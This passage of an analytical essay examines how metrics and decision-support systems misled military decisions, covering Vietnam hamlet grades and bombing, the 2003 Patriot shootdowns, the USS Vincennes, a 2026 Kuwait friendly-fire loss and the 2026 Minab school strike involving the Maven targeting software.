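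The results apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a slightly worse grade. They don't cover strikes on important targets located by intelligence, which aircraft would have carried out whatever the hamlet's grade. The findings also may not hold in every war. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall, who found that insurgent attacks in Chechnya fell substantially in villages after shelling.

### The Army and the Marines

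The same study also compares whole strategies. The Marines commanded the northernmost of South Vietnam's four military regions, and the Army commanded the region next to it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and large search-and-destroy operations. The Marines put small units into villages, worked with local security forces, and built schools and clinics. To measure progress, the Army preferred the body count, the ratio of American to enemy deaths, days of large-scale operations and the amount of ammunition used, while the Marines tracked what they put into local security and development.

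Dell and Querubin compared 302 hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary. On the Marine side, armed Viet Cong were 56 percentage points less likely to be present and attacks on hamlets were 48 points less likely. Schooling and health care were also better there. But the Viet Cong's political branch was about equally active on both sides, and the difference on a combined index of security was not statistically significant. In opinion surveys covering a wider area, people in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans.

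Rates of Viet Cong attack had been similar on both sides of the boundary before the Marines arrived, which supports the comparison. But the comparison is weaker evidence than the bombing results because it depends on one boundary, and the services differed in other ways, such as how long an officer stayed with a combat unit. The study cannot show which part of the Marine approach helped, or whether that approach was better than staying out of the war.

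### Did the numbers mislead commanders?

Daddis disputes the familiar account of the war that blames the body count. An introduction to an interview with him on OUPblog gives a version of that account, saying that McNamara's analysts stressed countable things over signs of morale and support. Daddis calls the idea that the Army simply used body counts an "inaccurate simplification". In *A Problem of Metrics* (2009), he points to the vast number of reports that the Defense Department and the command in Vietnam produced on other subjects. An article in War on the Rocks adds that the hamlet scores came from one of dozens of systems, and that nobody could make sense of all the data without a clearer strategy.

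Dell and Querubin cite Daddis for the argument that officials relied on summary statistics such as the hamlet scores without thinking carefully about what they implied for policy. On this view, officials had plenty of information but interpreted it badly. Ben Connable's study for RAND, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), puts more of the blame on the method. It argues that centralised, quantitative assessment suits counterinsurgency poorly because the environment is so unpredictable, and proposes "contextual assessment" instead. A summary in Small Wars Journal describes the main problem as overreliance on aggregated figures. If Connable is right, even a more thoughtful official in Saigon would have struggled, because adding up reports from thousands of hamlets removes the local detail that explains them.

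There is good evidence that leaders also disregarded bad news. In December 1965, President Lyndon Johnson asked McNamara whether there was "no sure victory" whatever they did militarily. McNamara agreed and said they had been too optimistic. The attrition goal followed two months later. During 1966 McNamara began urging Johnson to find a way out, and he lost influence within the administration. When firepower did not end the war quickly, military leaders concluded that they had not used enough of it. Measures could not easily have changed the mind of anyone who took both success and failure as reasons to continue.

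This cannot be the whole explanation, because the bombing study shows that the grades affected decisions. If planners had ignored them, hamlets just below a cut-off would have been bombed as heavily as those just above it. Leaders in Washington may have disregarded inconvenient evidence while planners in Vietnam acted on the letter grades.

### A wrong goal or a misread situation

The body count and the hamlet scores give different answers to the two diagnostic questions.

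Even a completely accurate count of enemy dead would have been a bad basis for decisions in Vietnam, because it left out recruitment. If the count was designed for conventional war, it was a proxy used outside its range, since it had worked well enough in Normandy. But officials wrote the 1966 attrition goal for Vietnam, knowing that they faced insurgents. A Marine Corps manual had warned in 1962 that a military campaign against guerrillas also needed civil assistance to remove the causes of resistance. The problem was foreseeable, so the body count as the Army used it after 1966 is better described as a wrong goal.

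The hamlet score was a more reasonable goal than the body count. It covered local government and the economy as well as attacks, so raising hamlets' grades was close to the American goal. The program did not recommend bombing low-graded hamlets. Planners chose to do so because they believed it would weaken the Viet Cong, and they would have held back if they had known its actual effects. The bombing was therefore mainly a case of a misread situation, since planners could have an accurate grade for a hamlet and still be wrong about what a strike would do.

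## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at incoming aircraft and missiles. A battery's crew may have only a minute to question what is on their screen, whereas American planners in Vietnam worked out most air attacks in advance and had time to question a hamlet's grade. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed all three people on board.

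Patriot did well against Iraqi missiles in the same war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successful and the ninth as probably successful. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, puts the total at eleven engagements, including the two against friendly aircraft.

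A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object, and software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes Patriot a borderline case of decision support.

In Iraq the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general role against aircraft. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

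### The loss of Tornado ZG710

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, ZG710 was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming directly towards them. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The crew fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

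The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. A Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal with a code. The inquiry concluded that ZG710's IFF equipment had a fault the crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not have displayed. Ground staff had tested Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF request during the mission.

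A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, according to the inquiry. The software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the silence could not serve as an independent check on the classification.

All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, argues that these codes would have provided a double check. They would have done so only if ZG710 could still send a Mode 1 reply, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

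Information from other radars would have been more independent. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them the wider airspace. The inquiry thought that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

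McCarthy adds that the radio relay was too slow for anyone to ask headquarters about an incoming missile. It would have been fast enough for headquarters to tell the crew earlier to narrow the criteria, and the crew could have typed in the new values by hand.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if it had really been a missile. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and did not focus on the threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

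The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to the base. Planners had written these without considering the positions of the Patriot batteries.

McCarthy's thesis uses an accident model by Nancy Leveson of MIT, in which accidents mostly happen when a controller's picture of a process does not match the process. In this case, the Patriot crew mistakenly believed they were shooting at a missile, the Tornado's crew mistakenly believed their IFF was working, and commanders mistakenly believed a ground check was enough to ensure it would work in the air. The inquiry lists eight contributory factors. It is firm about what a Mode 4 reply would have done, but more cautious about the effect of waiting or of a better picture of the airspace.

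### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They kept the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries receiving the order were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Readying the launchers therefore had the same effect as an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired at the false track.

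The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles hit the F-18 as Lieutenant Nathan White flew it back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The newer type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile for the seeker to find, and it picked up the nearby F-18 instead. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

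The standby arrangement was supposed to give people more control, but it made an ordinary preparatory order dangerous. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or did not remember what this meant for the launchers. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this recommendation hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

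The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. The batteries did not fire again, and luckily Iraq launched no more missiles for them to intercept.

### Firing rules from a nuclear defence

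Hawley once asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the logic for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said it was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly from the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in the opening of a nuclear war. Once someone gave permission to start, the computer did most of the remaining work.

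A high tolerance of error made sense for Safeguard because it would have had little friendly traffic to hit by mistake at high altitude, and a missed warhead could have meant a nuclear explosion in the United States. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to identify.

A simple calculation shows why the same firing rule does not suit both jobs. Let p be the probability that a track is a hostile missile. Let M be the cost of letting a real missile through, and A the cost of firing at something else. Firing has the lower expected cost when

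p × M > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + M).

If missing a warhead is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken launch, it is worth firing at anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a warhead. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is as bad as missing a warhead, the threshold rises to 50%.

Hawley writes that when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Early studies, some of them his, had found the logic too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

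In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, in engagements too fast and complex for people to control step by step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident in the system after the war and went on to reduce the crews' training and experience.

The link to Safeguard rests on one engineer's remark. Hawley is also not neutral, because he wrote a paper in 1992 warning the Army about automatic mode. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion, that Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training to trust its software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

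### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Board's evidence for the mismatch was a ratio. In 30 days Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, each of which is one flight by one aircraft. The Board gives this as 4,000 friendly aircraft to every enemy missile. (Dividing the two numbers gives about 4,600.)

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of missiles and wrongly flags 1% of aircraft. These rates are hypothetical and were not measured on Patriot. The table shows how the classifier would perform in two scenarios with different numbers of missiles and aircraft.

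| | Heavy missile attack | Board's ratio for Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Friendly aircraft | 1,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Missiles flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Aircraft flagged by mistake | 10 | 40,000 |
| Share of flagged objects that are missiles | 99% | 2.4% |
| Share of all objects classified correctly | 99% | 99% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns, but a crew that fires at everything it flags would be right 99% of the time in the missile attack and wrong almost 98% of the time in Iraq. Training crews to trust the system is therefore sensible for the missile attack but disastrous for Iraq. For half of the flags to be right at the Board's ratio, the classifier could flag no more than about 1 aircraft in 4,000.

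A rule for firing on flagged targets that suits the nuclear defence would be wrong for a battery surrounded by friendly aircraft. A flagged target with a 2.4% chance of being hostile is far above the nuclear defence's firing threshold of 0.1%, but the battery's threshold is 50%.

A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor had the same error rates, both would flag about 980 of the 1,000 missiles but only 400 of the 4,000,000 aircraft, so about 71% of the objects flagged by both would be missiles. With ZG710, the Patriot crew's only other evidence was the missing IFF reply, which the software had already used.

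Mode 4 was also a weak check. The Board found that it performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. If friendly aircraft often fail to answer, a missing reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile.

Patriot crews shot down far fewer aircraft than the table might suggest. If each of about 60 batteries had observed each of the 41,000 flights, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be fewer than one per million. Still, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. These figures count only launches, so they do not show how many aircraft the software misclassified without anyone firing.

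The Board's ratio may understate the problem for the Tornado, ZG710. All nine enemy missiles in the ratio were ballistic, but the software had classified ZG710 as an anti-radiation missile. If Iraq used few or no anti-radiation missiles, an alarm for one was less likely to be true than an alarm for a ballistic missile.

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane because Iraq's air force was grounded. He is right about aeroplanes, but the rule would not have helped a crew whose screen showed a missile. That crew needed to know how often the missile symbol was wrong.

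### Which fault it was, and what the Army changed

Both shootdowns were cases of a misread situation. The answer to the first diagnostic question is no, because destroying missiles aimed at the battery or at the troops it protected would have done no harm in the design situation. The answer to the second is yes, because a true picture would have shown a friendly Tornado in one case and empty sky in the other, and there would have been no reason to fire at either.

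The firing rule complicates this. How broad its criteria should be depends on how many false alarms are acceptable, which is a judgement about harm rather than a factual question. Using criteria suited to a heavy missile attack among thousands of friendly aircraft is like using a proxy outside the range where it works. The rule would have been harmless if the battery had a perfect picture of its surroundings, but no battery does, so repairing only the sensors would leave a rule that turns small errors into launches.

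The Board called for more operator control, a fix for Mode 4, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. McCarthy recommended matching the criteria to the threats in each theatre, but warned against making them so narrow that a battery misses a real missile.

More human control does not guarantee better decisions. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley doubts they can, because people are very bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. But he also thinks a large missile attack would overwhelm operators who tried to control every launch, so crews can trust the system too little as well as too much.

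After 2003, the Army added more oversight of launch decisions and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. But in 2017 he wrote that training was still too short, and that similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

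### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the ship's computers had tracked correctly. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

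Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with recordings from Aegis, the ship's system for tracking targets and directing weapons. The recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded in his review that Aegis had worked as designed and its sensor data were accurate.

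The crew thought the aircraft was an F-14 because the ship had received, only once, an identification signal that they associated with Iranian fighters. An operator had pointed the receiving equipment at the Bandar Abbas area, and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

The reports about altitude are harder to explain. A crew member told the others that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although his console would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he accepted the report and passed it on. The large screens that the captain and his senior officers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

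General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, endorsed an explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who already believe that an attack is under way may reject data that do not fit. This could happen without anyone aboard distrusting Aegis if the crew relied on each other's reports more than on the display.

Aegis therefore tracked the aircraft's movements correctly, and the error arose as information passed from the display to the captain. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Training a Patriot crew to doubt its software might have saved ZG710, but the Vincennes crew needed to check the correct data on their consoles.

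### Objections to the Vincennes inquiry

Blaming the crew was convenient for the Navy. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that naval leaders had feared for weeks that the shootdown would discredit the already controversial Aegis. Fogarty was not independent, since he was director of policy and plans at the command responsible for American forces in the Gulf, and he submitted his report to its commander.

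The finding that Aegis was accurate has better support than this might suggest. Data from another American ship, USS Sides, corroborated the airliner's flight path. The finding also contradicted the Pentagon's earlier position. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* reports that officials at first described an aircraft flying much faster than an airliner normally would at low altitude.

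The judgement that the captain acted reasonably is more open to dispute. Crowe wrote that, given what the captain believed, "there was no other prudent or responsible course." But the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* notes that the Sides identified the same aircraft as non-hostile seconds before the launch. The comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes was in a gunfight at the time.

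The reviewers also disagreed about how much the misreading mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. The inquiry could not reconcile the crew's reports with the recordings.

Crowe wrote that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done much the same. If he is right, an accurate altitude report alone would not have saved the airliner. His argument points to another problem, the local instructions, which required ships to treat every aircraft or vessel coming from Iran as an assumed enemy until they had identified it. Crist ordered a correction. Like Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, the instructions were very broad for a busy airspace.

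Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for the deaths because it had started the fight at sea and let an airliner fly into it. He found no culpable conduct aboard the Vincennes. The Department of Defense file contains a memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense withdrew an administrative censure that Crist had reported. The lack of punishment is compatible with the evidence that the crew made serious mistakes, and Crowe called for better displays.

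### The 2026 shootdown in Kuwait

Friendly fire remains a problem for American air defences. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down a Navy Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Both crew members survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a Navy investigation found that rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the incident.

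The evidence about a later incident in Kuwait is much more limited. On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over the country during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the aircraft down by mistake, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026).

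Accounts conflict over which weapon shot down the three US F-15s. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with early incident reports, said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. Its sources said Kuwaiti forces were already on edge after an Iranian drone killed six American troops. Reuters could not independently verify the account, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. On 5 March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* said the general consensus was that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery was responsible.

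In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that US Congressional Research Service data listed all three losses as friendly fire. This supports the official description but does not show who fired or why.

Nobody can answer the two diagnostic questions without knowing which weapon fired, what its displays showed and whether anyone relied on them. Despite its headline about AI, the New Lines article gives no evidence that an AI system chose the targets, and it says the public may never learn whether software or human error was to blame.

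## The strike on the school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and American records still classed the site as military.

Much more evidence has come out about Minab than about the Kuwait shootdown, but most of it comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. Its sources include officials directly involved in the inquiry.

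Casualty figures differ. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports at least 175 dead, citing Iranian state media. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, also cites Iranian state media but reports 168 children and 14 adults killed. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials, who say at least 168 people were killed in total. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

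The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that the CIA had told Trump the missile did not look like an American Tomahawk, but changed its assessment within 24 hours. In March a US official told The Washington Post that the initial investigation pointed to the American military, and that the probable cause was an intelligence error.

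### From naval base to school

The table combines officials' accounts with satellite images, which show the site changing over more than a decade. Two of the table's entries come from a CNN report summarised in Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

| Date | Change or observation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base share one compound | Harici |
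| 2015 to early 2016 | Walls cut the school off from the base, and it gets its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls stand beside a soccer pitch | Los Angeles Times |
| 2019 | An American analyst logs changes to the site | Los Angeles Times |
| 2022 | More walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it | The Washington Post |
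| December 2025 | Dozens of children play in the schoolyard | Harici |

An Amnesty International analysis that Livingstone cites dates the main wall to between 2013 and 2016, while the Los Angeles Times says the work on walls and entrances appears to have finished by 2017. Either way, the American military had at least about nine years to notice the walls.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the main American database of potential targets. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the Minab entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike.

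The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's audit office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a separate tool with no link to this database, so anyone who opened the site's main record would have missed the note. The Decoder reports that officials reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after the warning.

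Repeated reviews give little protection against error if every reviewer reads the same outdated record. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also lacked an independent check.

In the weeks before the war, analysts tried to update thousands of records but ran out of time. They started with moving targets and sites that posed an immediate threat to American forces, according to Harici. Fixed sites had low priority, so the record for the facility next to the school was more than ten years old when the war began.

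The databases contained automated warnings that such records needed checking. Only a senior officer could approve a target for the strike list, and Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school.

### What Maven does and does not do

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that trained computer vision software to recognise people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage and other images. Commanders now plan and coordinate operations with the Maven Smart System, related software made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times.

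Accounts by former officials and people familiar with the system suggest that a fixed site such as Minab reaches a strike list roughly as follows:

1. Specialist analysts designate a building as a potential target, often years in advance, and enter it in a database.
2. Planners use Maven to generate a list of targets from the database, sometimes with the help of AI tools such as Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.
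3. They adjust the list to favour chosen measures. Lowell gives the examples of distance to the target and the probability of destroying it.
4. Legal advisers and other staff review the targets, and a commander approves them.

The school was already misclassified when it was entered into Maven. People involved in the inquiry said it was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility and was among the targets recommended for the first day.

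The Washington Post reported that Maven "suggested targets" for the war, issued their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A former senior defense official warned the newspaper against assuming that software had discovered the Minab site, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Both accounts can be true if Maven's suggestions included sites selected from existing records.

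Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that the military's AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, and less with fixed sites already identified. Language models in the system scan and summarise documents. Computer vision software can compare satellite images for changes, but a human reviewer would usually have to notice something odd first and ask for the comparison. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

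Maven does not authorise strikes either. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, human approval would have protected the school only if the person approving the strike had a way to find out that the record was wrong.

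### A thousand targets in a day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order left less time to settle on targets and created a sense of urgency.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times. The work includes assessing how each target fits the operation's aims. Checking whether a building is still a military site is a separate task, so the faster method did not necessarily remove that check. But it gave staff less time to notice a problem.

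American doctrine also has an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder says it remains unclear whether Centcom started the process for these targets.

The Pentagon had other specialists who might have helped. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. These teams map where civilians live and work, assess whether they are present, and suggest less dangerous ways to carry out a strike. Hegseth dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

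Nobody from the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials blamed the staff cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. These reviews were routine but not mandatory, and the Los Angeles Times says it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

The time needed to check targets depends heavily on the number of staff. Suppose it takes half an hour to compare one target's record with a recent satellite image and a public map. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day could finish in five days, while one person would need fifty days, but Centcom had other analysts who could have shared the work. Even 500 hours would be little compared with the "thousands of hours" that, according to the Israeli military, the two countries spent identifying sites to strike.

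### Competing explanations

In March, Albergotti reported that human error was to blame. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images. Analysts had also missed public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

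Later accounts support this explanation of why the record was wrong. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made the mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. This claim is harder to accept, because the military was already using AI tools in its planning and still did not catch the mistake, though a program might well have found the school if someone had told it to look.

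The officials who spoke to Bloomberg put more weight on how people used those tools. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the error.

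Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. An officer could therefore believe that the software has checked the data even if the contract leaves that job to the government.

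That belief changes what an officer would conclude from the absence of a flag. Suppose 10% of records are badly out of date. If Maven caught 90% of those and raised no false alarms, only about 1.1% of unflagged records would be badly out of date. If Maven didn't check for outdated records, 10% would be. An officer who wrongly assumed it did would underestimate the risk about ninefold, even if Maven did everything its maker had promised.

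After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This is some evidence that a software check was feasible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier. Nobody has published a test of how many stale records the function finds.

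CNN's account of the ignored warnings complicates the claim of over-reliance on Maven. If senior commanders saw that the records were out of date and approved the targets anyway, they did not need a warning from Maven. The warnings may have reached the commanders but not the staff who trusted Maven, or they may not have carried over from the databases into Maven, but this is unclear from the published reports.

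The warnings may also have been too general to help much. Harici reports that multiple targets had records more than ten years old. A warning about age would have been the same for a working naval base as for a base that had become a school. It gave commanders a reason to send the targets back for checking, but they could not tell from it which one was a mistake.

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's finding also covered a strike on Lamerd the same day, which killed 22 people.

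The mission's report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, a White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission criticized the failure to verify the target, and that criticism applies whether a person or a program put the school on the list.

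### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon inquiry could settle some of these disputes. It began in March under a general from outside Centcom, who submitted an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. Centcom then kept the report. A US official told Cohen that further examination of failures going back years had caused the delay.

By early July, the military had also not ordered the review that usually follows a noteworthy strike, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said the review could have gone ahead alongside the inquiry, while the US official said the inquiry was meant to replace it.

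In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to delay publication of the report on the strike until after the US elections at the earliest. Draft defense bills in both houses of Congress included language to force its release. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. The Army report covered in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* is about a different event, the attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

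### Would a current record have spared the school?

The reported objective was to find and rank military sites whose destruction would cripple Iran's forces. In the design situation, where the records of military sites are accurate, pursuing that objective perfectly would not have sent missiles into a school, so the answer to the first diagnostic question is no.

Military experts told Albergotti that the target would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school, so accurate information would probably have prevented the strike. The same planners, with the same software and aims, would then have struck somewhere else. On this evidence, Minab was a misread situation, and the error came from an old record rather than a faulty sensor.

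An early account leaves some doubt about whether the school building was the intended target. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether the military hit the school by accident or mistook it for the depot. If the missiles were meant for another building, correcting the school's own record might not have prevented the strike. Another intended target is less likely given later accounts from officials in the inquiry, who describe the school site itself passing through Maven as a target.

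A ranking that ignores the age of a record may also be a proxy used outside the range where it works. Suppose that hitting a civilian site is 1,000 times as bad as hitting a military one is good. A strike is then worthwhile only if the chance that the site is civilian is below about 0.1%, by the same arithmetic as Patriot's firing threshold. Neither distance nor the probability of destruction indicates that chance. Leaving it out does little harm if analysts check every record shortly before a strike, but without that check a ten-year-old record ranks the same as one from last week.

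Sorting targets by the probability of destruction could even favour those whose records were most likely to be out of date. Buildings are easier to hit than moving targets, so they would tend to rank high, and analysts had given fixed sites low priority for updating. No published account identifies the measures the planners used for the first day, so this is a possible weakness of the method, not an established cause of the strike.

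### Was speed the wrong goal?

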